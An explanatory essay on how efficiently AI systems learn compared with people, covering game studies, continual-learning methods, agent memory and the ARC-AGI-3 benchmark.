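In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on what they already know. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made versions that hid or changed familiar cues but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

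| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen rotated, so things fall sideways | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 |
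| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All of the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the last version, the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 40, and people explored almost at random. The true average time to finish may be longer than 20 minutes, because many people gave up even though the researchers raised the pay.

The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to compare people with a reinforcement learning agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations. People finished it in about 3,000 actions and the agent took about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar graphics, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million, which reduced the ratio to about 600. In further tests, the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, but hiding other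 cues made no significant difference to it.

Hiding the visual cues in the full game made people about 11 times slower, so prior knowledge makes a large difference. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, the agent would still need over 100 times as many actions as a person. This estimate is crude, and part of the remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version people knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they found the game extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

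This seems to conflict with a result from the Atari study. When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite, people's first scores didn't fall (they averaged 417, against 356 without blurring, which is not a significant difference). But the ice floes and igloos were still recognisable, and knowing that something is a bird helps little in a game where birds push the player's character. Both studies suggest that general assumptions, such as that the world contains distinct objects, matter more than facts about particular objects.

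Reading instructions or watching someone play helped people much more than clear pictures did. Players who first read the instruction manual averaged 1,848 points on their first attempt, and those who watched an 86-second video of someone playing averaged 1,144. Players without this help took about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. Language models can use a manual, which the network couldn't, so the 2017 comparison may be a poor guide to how current models would do.

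### How far algorithms have caught up

Algorithms for learning Atari games have improved greatly. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, gets about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its average across 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, according to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. The system learns to predict how the game will respond and uses these predictions to test moves before making them. It also learns repeatedly from old play. Both take more computation for each step of real play.

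Results vary widely between games, which the average doesn't show. EfficientZero V2 beat the human baseline in 15 of the 26. In nine others, including Frostbite and Amidar, the human baseline beat every deep reinforcement learning system in the comparison. In Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points, while the human score was about 70,000. Most of the games it loses badly require long exploration with few rewards. Two hours is also eight times the 15 minutes that Tsividis and colleagues gave their players. The gap has therefore shrunk from a factor of about a thousand to a factor of ten or less in games with frequent rewards, but remains very wide in others.

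Byrnes objects to counting only real play. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games, and he says that number would still matter to him even if all but 100 of the games could have taken place inside the program's own model. He has a point if the question is whether the brain uses a better algorithm. For learning on the job, however, real experience is the better measure, because an employer can buy more computation but can't let an AI lose a thousand customers while it practises.

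### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

Many people object that an adult brings prior knowledge to a new task. In the LessWrong essay's example, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of training in how the world works. Evolution might have supplied still more. On this view, the fair comparison is between an adult and a pretrained model, both facing a new task.

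The word count already includes childhood, but the comparisons with games and driving do not. Patel tries to include it for driving. He says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

The mileage in the LessWrong essay allows a rough check. A 16-year-old has lived about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are about 70 times the teenager's total. Neither figure measures how much data the companies needed, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, but the gap in driving may be much smaller than Patel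 suggests.

The essay's author thinks the size of the computer in the car is a large part of the problem. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the network to less than a thousandth as many weights as the brain has connections. Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could take in 18 years of varied experience, practise driving for 30 hours and then drive as well as a person. He says companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because it would be much easier than what they do now. Though nobody has tried it, the essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience.

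The standard reply to the point about evolution is that the genome is too small. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critique of AI hype on a Wellesley College website, gives about 700 megabytes. The lower figure is the better measure of information. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record:

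3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes

The human brain has about 150 trillion connections, or 25,000 for every bit of information in the genome. Evolution therefore can't have set each connection individually, the way training sets a model's weights. It can't have stored a particular language in the genome either, because children learn whichever one they grow up with.

A few hundred megabytes may still be enough to describe a very good way of learning. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for the learning process. Dubey and colleagues point out that by the age of two months, infants seem to expect objects to hold together and move as wholes. So evolution may explain why people learn efficiently, but an employer who needs someone to learn a job quickly benefits from that efficiency whatever its source.

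Patel also has a reply that doesn't depend on the genome. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want to add to a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning can also involve hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. The LessWrong essay replies that a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. Both can be right, because Patel describes learning that changes the weights and the essay describes in-context learning.

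### Bigger models

Larger models need less data to reach the same level, and the brain has about 15 times as many connections as one of the largest AI models is rumoured to have weights. Patel argues that size can't make up the difference. Researchers have found that the error of a language model in training roughly follows

L = E + A/Wᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where W is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from experiments. When a developer divides computation well between a bigger model and more data, the two fractions are about equal. With unlimited weights, the first fraction disappears, so the second can double without raising the error. Since β is about 0.3, doubling it means dividing D by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10.

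An infinitely large model would therefore still need about a tenth of the data. The LessWrong essay adds that reading the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. Together, unlimited size and rereading might cut the data needed by a factor of 40, far short of 270,000. But researchers fitted the formula to existing kinds of network, so it doesn't rule out that a different design would learn much faster.

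### Efficiency in training and within a session

All the ratios for language describe training from scratch, but the argument about jobs concerns a trained model starting work somewhere unfamiliar. A model might need 36 trillion tokens to become competent and still learn an office's habits from one page of instructions. Critics who think training in advance is enough therefore care more about how efficiently a model learns within a session.

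Training efficiency becomes important again if the experience of a job won't fit into the context. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 hours of work over six months would come to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4 accepts 1 million tokens, so a system with that limit would have to leave out more than half of the experience, rely on notes, or train on it. Each of Cursor's updates uses billions of tokens, hundreds of times what one employee would take in over those six months. Patel expects AI will need to store experience in its weights, because people compress what they learn and this helps them apply it to new cases.

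The argument about jobs therefore depends on how quickly a trained model improves with real experience of a new task, compared with a qualified adult who is also new to it. The Atari and platform-game studies can't show this, because their networks started untrained. The LessWrong essay suggests that in-context learning is approaching human efficiency on abstract puzzles, but it gives no direct comparison with people. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench test pretrained models against human baselines, but on games rather than jobs.

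## Three ways a model might learn after release

A model deployed in an unfamiliar setting can learn from its context, from notes, or from changes to its weights. Researchers published tests of all three methods in 2026, and each method fails in a different way.

### Context

For each new token, a language model runs a forward pass, a calculation that goes once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can look up results that the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, and the model stores these results to avoid recomputing them. Over a long session, information about the task builds up in this store while the weights stay the same. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that this counts as learning in the mathematical sense, although the model relies on prior knowledge and on the examples it is given.

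*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) relies on context alone. The researchers train a model to classify things from labelled examples, then freeze it. When new classes arrive, they save a few examples of each and put the whole collection into the context whenever the model has to classify something. New classes can't overwrite old ones because the old examples are still there. But the collection keeps growing, and once it exceeds the lengths used in training, the researchers may have to use smaller random samples of it.

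A long context preserves exact wording, the order of events and failed attempts. Compaction keeps the gist, so it can lose a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests for this loss with chains of tasks in web apps. For example, an agent has to create a Gmail label, rename it and apply it to a particular email. DeepSeek-v3.2 completed 70% of one-step chains, 30% of three-step chains, 23% of five-step chains and none of the ten-step chains. The researchers attribute the decline to the model losing details it needed when the session record outgrew the context and had to be summarised.

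The Gmail figures don't establish this. A model with perfect memory that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete about 34% of three-step chains, 17% of five-step chains and 3% of ten-step chains, close to the actual results. The evidence from a contacts app is better, because the same model completed 85% of five-step chains there but only 8% of ten-step chains. That is a much steeper fall than five more chances to fail would explain, though only 12 chains had ten steps.

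The researchers also found that a larger context window did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepts 1 million tokens, about eight times as many as DeepSeek-v3.2, yet it completed only 7% of the three-step Gmail chains. They infer that models have trouble using a long record, not just fitting it into the context window. But Flash-Lite is a weaker model that also did worse on single steps, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of context length.

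### Can a frozen model learn how to learn?

Steven Byrnes argues that no length of context can replace changes to the weights. He imagines a network that starts out playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of training, each of which changes its weights. A second network, a transformer like those behind language models, observes this training and learns to predict the player's moves, and then its developers freeze its weights. The player would keep improving with more training. Byrnes asks whether the frozen imitator would improve in the same way, beyond anything it had seen.

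Byrnes thinks it would not. Serious learning, he argues, is a very long series of steps that build on one another, and the only practical way to find out where millions of steps lead is to carry them out. The imitator can't do that, because its weights are fixed and a forward pass allows only as many sequential steps as the network has layers. It can copy strategies it saw the player use, and perhaps imitate a few steps of learning. He concludes that continual learning will need code that changes the weights, and he extends the argument to models trained by reinforcement learning.

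In his other thought experiment, a developer trains a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to work through all of this again in every forward pass. A student who spends weeks on the same books changes her brain as she reads, so she can later understand pages that meant nothing to her at first.

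The best reply in the discussion that followed is that a model can write down what it has worked out in its later layers, and its early layers can then read those words on the next pass. This removes the limit on the number of sequential steps. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit it, and to look for a better one when it detects that it hasn't understood. The reader who made this reply agrees that current models are bad at this, and claims only that further scaling could plausibly produce the ability.

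Byrnes answers that such an explanation is just another page of the textbook. The model must still make sense of everything in its context in a single forward pass before it writes the next token, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a model with no linear algebra in its weights. So they disagree about whether a good enough explanation exists and whether a model could learn to write it.

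Experiments could settle much of this, but nobody has run the one with linear algebra. Byrnes also proposes an easier test, which is to stop recording the game-playing network well before it masters the game, train an imitator on the recording, and see whether the imitator keeps improving. He says the papers he has read on this kind of training don't report such a result. One reader trained a small network on 50-step records of an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and reports that the network kept learning until step 100. That network was recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from step to step, so the limit Byrnes describes for transformers doesn't apply to it.

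Even if Byrnes is right, his argument may not apply to most jobs. Learning which columns are unreliable, as the data engineer did, doesn't require new concepts that build on each other. Byrnes thinks that someone who had read billions of lines of code could complete an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. His argument matters most for work that develops new ideas over years, such as founding a field of science.

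### How note-taking agents work

When an agent with external memory finishes a task, it summarises what happened and saves the summary under a label. When another task arrives, a search program compares it with the labels and puts the summaries that match best into the context. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes such a system. The system separates facts the agent read in files from lessons it inferred from how the user works, and it moves useful parts of the current session into the permanent store when the task ends. If a company's agents share the store, each can use the lessons the others learned.

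Many systems also consolidate their notes. As new experience comes in, the model rewrites the notes and merges similar records into general lessons. This keeps the store small, and a general lesson should apply to more cases than the record of a single task. In practice the results have been disappointing. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, says that stored experience rarely compounds. On Continual Learning Bench, plain in-context learning did better than dedicated memory systems.

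### Why notes decay

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated consolidation first helps and then does harm. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with notes distilled from 8 earlier sessions, but 20% of the time with notes distilled from 128, the same as with no notes.

One experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes on the whole set at once, it still solved all 19.

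The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. If the researchers chose the 19 puzzles because the model had happened to solve them, it would have failed some of them on another try anyway. They also ran a larger version ten times, using 33 puzzles the model could solve without notes. The model solved an average of 58.5% per run without notes, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. A loss of 20 percentage points is a better estimate, and it is still large for an agent that had seen the answers.

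To find out which part of the process causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6 |

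The paper concludes that rewriting is the most damaging single step, but its table suggests that old notes do at least as much harm by influencing new ones. An early mistake can shape every later note, even if the model never edits anything. Forbidding rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old notes raised it by another 20.

The researchers identify three kinds of mistake: the model groups experiences that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and learns the details of a few examples instead of the general method. In the shopping experiment, one note encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted the note.

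Stronger models had the same trouble when a coding agent managed its own notes on ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No notes (%) | Best score (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Some decline from the best score is inevitable, because the highest point of any noisy curve is partly luck. Comparing the final score with the score without notes avoids this problem. After 400 steps, two of the models did worse than they had without notes, one did the same, and only Claude Sonnet 5 did better.

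### Raw records and general lessons

These results seem to favour keeping raw records and never summarising them. In a simulated household described in text, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with raw records in its context, and between 58% and 85% with notes from methods that distil lessons. But Zhang and colleagues don't consider raw records a lasting solution, because the records grow without limit and are hard to combine.

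Raw records can also mislead an agent when the work changes. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) argues that external memory doesn't remove the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Adding new records doesn't overwrite old experience, as updating weights can, but old and new experience compete for space in the context, and a search can return the wrong records.

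The test used two household tasks. In the easier task, the agent had to put an object somewhere, and in the harder one it had to clean the object first. Each task had 200 training examples, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The table gives success rates on the harder task.

| Form of memory | Trained on the harder task only (%) | Trained on the easier task first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 80.5 | 71.0 |
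| General lessons | 65.5 | 72.0 |

With raw records, the agent tended to copy the earlier procedure and skip the cleaning. Almost all the harm occurred in cases the model couldn't solve without memory, where success dropped by 26 points. These cases probably suffered most because they depend most on what the search returns. General lessons carried over better because they didn't prescribe a procedure. In a second environment, a grid world, experience of the easier task lowered success on the harder one from 53.5% to 46.0% with raw records and raised it from 46.0% to 55.0% with general lessons.

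How the notes are organised also matters. In the grid world, experience of the easier task added 15 points when the system stored each lesson separately and 9 points when it bundled all the lessons from a task. But the system with separate lessons started lower and still finished behind, at 47% against 55%.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should keep raw records for work that repeats and draw general lessons cautiously for work that changes. The data engineer needs both, because raw records of her queries are useful only until the company restructures the database. After that, the old queries still look relevant but no longer work.

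Grouping related records may make consolidation safer. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort records by underlying workflow before extracting skills, and report less forgetting and better transfer between tasks. Zhang and colleagues similarly got better notes by consolidating each type of task separately. An agent might also learn to take better notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which feedback changes both the notes and the rules for what to save and retrieve.

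Leaving notes unedited also causes problems. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) says that unrestricted growth harms agents because errors spread through the memory. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that written notes go stale, contradict one another and become hard to check, and proposes storing experience as program code instead.

### Protecting old learning in the weights

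Older methods for updating weights without forgetting keep information from earlier training. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives estimates of each weight's importance and stored training data as examples.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, uses importance estimates. It adds the pull towards task A's weights that ordinary training on task B lacks. Instead of B's error alone, training minimises

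L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on A. Fᵢ estimates how much the network's performance on A depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 when Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.005 when Fᵢ is 1. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights that matter little to A.

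The method helped a network learn ten Atari games in sequence, though it did not match ten separate networks. As tasks accumulate, the method has to protect more weights, which leaves fewer free to change for new tasks. Its estimates of each weight's importance also become less reliable as the weights move away from the values they had when the estimates were made.

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training data for a new one. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) explains why this can work. A network that forgets task A when it later trains on task B can typically do both well if it trains on them together, so the forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. However, replay adds computation to every update and needs the old data, which someone adapting another company's model usually doesn't have.

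### Self-distillation

Self-distillation avoids the need for old data by using the model as its own teacher. In the original version, one copy of the model answers a question with a worked demonstration in its context. A second copy answers without the demonstration, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions match those of the first copy. The model then no longer needs the demonstration. The target answers come from the model itself, so they tend to stay close to what it already does, and training disturbs less of its other knowledge.

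This turns in-context learning into a lasting change in the weights, so it seems able to turn a day's work into a permanent skill. But in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues note that most earlier studies moved experience into the weights only once. When they repeated the process with existing methods, the model became progressively less capable instead of building on its gains. A model would need many such rounds to learn what a worker learns in six months.

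### Nested Learning and Hope

Google researchers have tried to build a different kind of network instead of protecting the weights of an ordinary one. In November 2025 they introduced this approach, Nested Learning, with a prototype called Hope. In a standard transformer, the context changes with every token, but the weights stay fixed after release. Hope adds speeds in between by dividing some of its weights into blocks that update at different intervals. A fast block can take in recent material, while a slow one changes only after much more text. Hope also learns part of its own update rule.

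Google reported that Hope did better than standard transformers and other recent designs of similar size at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding a particular fact in a long document. It also reported gains on tests of continual learning and of taking in new knowledge. The models in the main text-prediction tests had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. No published result shows a large version of Hope working in one role for months, getting better at it and keeping its earlier abilities. Slow blocks could also preserve outdated beliefs for longer, which the tests for finding a fact in a long document don't measure.

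### Eight methods under one protocol

Most of these studies compare versions of a single route, so they can't show whether notes or weight updates suit a given problem better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares eight methods on the same tests. All but one of the experiments start from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode off. The model goes through several stages in a fixed order, and after each one the researchers test it on every stage. Methods that retrain the whole model get 500 examples per stage and use each one once, which amounts to about 16 weight updates.

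The methods belong to four families:

- GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA rewrites the prompt, and ACE adds entries to a playbook of advice.
- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT is self-distillation, here with the model from the previous stage as the teacher.
- GRPO and SDPO learn from the model's own attempts. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average of a group, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.
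- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress context. Cartridges trains a small block that loads ahead of the prompt, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them.

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. SDPO finished above its starting levels on finance and biology but below on tool use. ACE, like GEPA but to a lesser degree, improved quickly on finance and then lost that gain during the biology stage. The two compression methods stayed flat or got worse.

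The second test used changed and unchanged Wikipedia facts. GEPA gained most on the changed facts but did worse on the unchanged ones. SDFT, which had done best in the first test, did badly in this one, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and didn't do worse on the unchanged ones.

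An appendix weakens this result. Many of the supposed changes were only reformatting or reordered lists, so the researchers removed them. They also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On the cleaned data, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, against 0.17 for the untrained model. This casts doubt on the claim that self-distillation corrupts stable knowledge, but still supports the claim that it is slow to update facts.

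For the third test, the model read companies' annual filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years, but its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. GRPO got worse, probably because a noisy reward often reinforces a wrong answer. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years. The 62% figure is uncertain because the last future year has only 50 test filings, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

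The final test tried only two of the methods on the Gmail chains. A model with 32 billion weights did better with ACE's playbook than without it at every chain length. Fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B from zero to 40% on three-step chains, 20% on five-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains. Neither result clearly shows learning on the job, because the fine-tuned model learned from larger models' successful runs rather than its own experience, and the researchers didn't set aside separate chains to test the playbook.

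| Method | New subjects | Changed facts | Yearly filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Fast gains, mostly lost | Largest gains, but unchanged facts suffer | Worse on future years |
| ACE | Similar, slightly steadier | Same pattern, smaller | Fits past years only |
| SFT | At least one score below its start | No gain on cleaned data | Near chance |
| SDFT | All scores at or above their start | No gain on cleaned data | Up to 62% on future years |
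| SDPO | Finance and biology above their start | Small gain on cleaned data | Stays accurate on future years |
| GRPO | At least one score below its start | Small gain, unchanged facts hold | Worse on all years |
| Cartridges | Flat or falling | Little change | 55–58% |
| In-place TTT | Flat or falling | Little change | 35–52% |

No method did well on every test. The researchers conclude that continual learning is not a single capability, because different kinds of change call for different kinds of update. A model learning a new subject benefits from stability, but to correct a fact it has to discard something it learned before. They warn against treating the results as a ranking of the methods, since a larger model or one in reasoning mode might behave differently. The small test sets, often with about 50 questions, are another reason for caution. The general conclusion is more reliable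 than any single result in the table, because it depends only on the order of the methods changing from one test to the next.

If each route suits a different kind of change, a system could combine them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* reports that fine-tuning often fails to carry over to new tasks, and that retrieving past experience often does worse than supervised training. The paper therefore combines the two by fine-tuning a model to make better use of the records it retrieves. Chan suggests another combination in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. If a model first works out from its context which task it is doing, training could change only the weights relevant to that task.

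### A separate model for every user

If one of these methods worked well enough to give every user a model that learns, the first obstacle would be cost. A server normally reads a model's weights from memory once and applies them to many users' requests together. If every user had different weights, the server would lose most of this saving. Storage would also grow. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 16 petabytes, and leading models are far larger.

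Small sets of added weights, like those Engram trains for each team, greatly reduce the memory and computation this takes. If they are a hundredth of the size of the model, each user needs 160 megabytes, and the server can still run the shared part for everyone at once. This may be enough for preferences and local habits, but we don't yet know if it is enough for the skills of an experienced worker.

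Privacy is harder to protect in weights than in notes. A user can read a note and delete it, but training spreads the influence of a document across many weights, and the model may later repeat parts of it. A company can delete all the weights added for a user, but it can't easily remove the influence of one document from them. Pooling many users' data would ease the shortage of experience that makes personal updates difficult, but the model could then reveal one customer's secrets to another.

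Personal models would also become inconsistent with one another. Two colleagues could ask the same question and get different answers because their copies had learned different things, and the developer might be unable to reproduce a fault that one of them reported. Chan points out that many evaluation and alignment methods are designed for a single model that doesn't change. Within months of testing one model, a developer would have to find a way to check a million different versions of it.

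## ARC-AGI-3: working out an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games that come without instructions. The player, whether a person or an AI, has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new compared with people. Unlike the networks in the Atari studies, the models have already learned a great deal before they start playing, as people have.

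### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, then sees the result. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, which random play can sometimes complete, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. In a maze game called tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through the maze and cope with guards and moving patrols.

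The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, which removes much of the advantage people had in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. The games still rely on very general assumptions, such as that objects persist and things fall.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a prize competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different mechanics, as a precaution against models that have trained on similar material. In an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a grid by their correct colours, although the prompt hadn't said which colour each number stood for. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

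A high score on the public games proves little. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level score is

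S = (h/a)²

and ARC Prize's documentation caps it at 1.15. Suppose the baseline is 30 actions and the AI takes 40. It scores (30/40)² = 0.5625, or about 56%. If it takes 60 actions, it scores 25%. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the baseline on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. An AI might match the baseline on the first two levels, take twice as many actions on the next two, and fail the last. Its score for the game would be

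(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 4.75/15, or about 32%

The final score is the average over all the games. It combines how far the AI gets with how efficiently it plays. An AI that finished every level but always took three times as many actions as the baseline would score 11%.

### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for each level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best person. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median among those who completed the level, because one lucky run could set the original baseline. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

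ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people completed each one. In its table for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get.

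Forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their statistics to get the result they wanted. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, which compares the best few of about ten people with a single model's average. But a model that scored under 1% was also far behind the average tester.

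### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table shows some of the scores on the semi-private games, using ARC Prize's own test software, which it now calls the Standard harness.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release, with the April scoring | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7 |

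At first, models made no progress on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, slightly less than Opus 4.6. Scores then rose by more than 60 percentage points between June and September.

The test also changed slightly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may have helped later models, but it can't explain much of the rise, since Opus 4.8 was apparently the first model to receive it and scored only 1.5%.

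ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize only had time to test it at one reasoning effort level, so its best possible score may be higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that ARC Prize credited the result to stronger logical reasoning. The model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

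Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it could solve. Scores may have risen so quickly because a model that begins to understand a game goes from almost no credit to nearly full credit.

### Was the difficulty in learning or in seeing?

Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The text versions couldn't match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that models had trouble making sense of the grids. *Transforming Integer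 Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) also argues that perception matters more than planning. It reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, which isn't comparable with Astra's score because competition programs have a nine-hour limit and commercial models don't.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper says perception was not the obstacle. Its evidence is that on a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. But that harness let the model run Python code on earlier frames, which could make up for poor perception. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. Part of the later improvement therefore probably came from models reading the grids better, but nobody has measured how much.

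### What the two harnesses carry forward

In July, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its recent moves and any notes it had included in its replies, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again on every turn.

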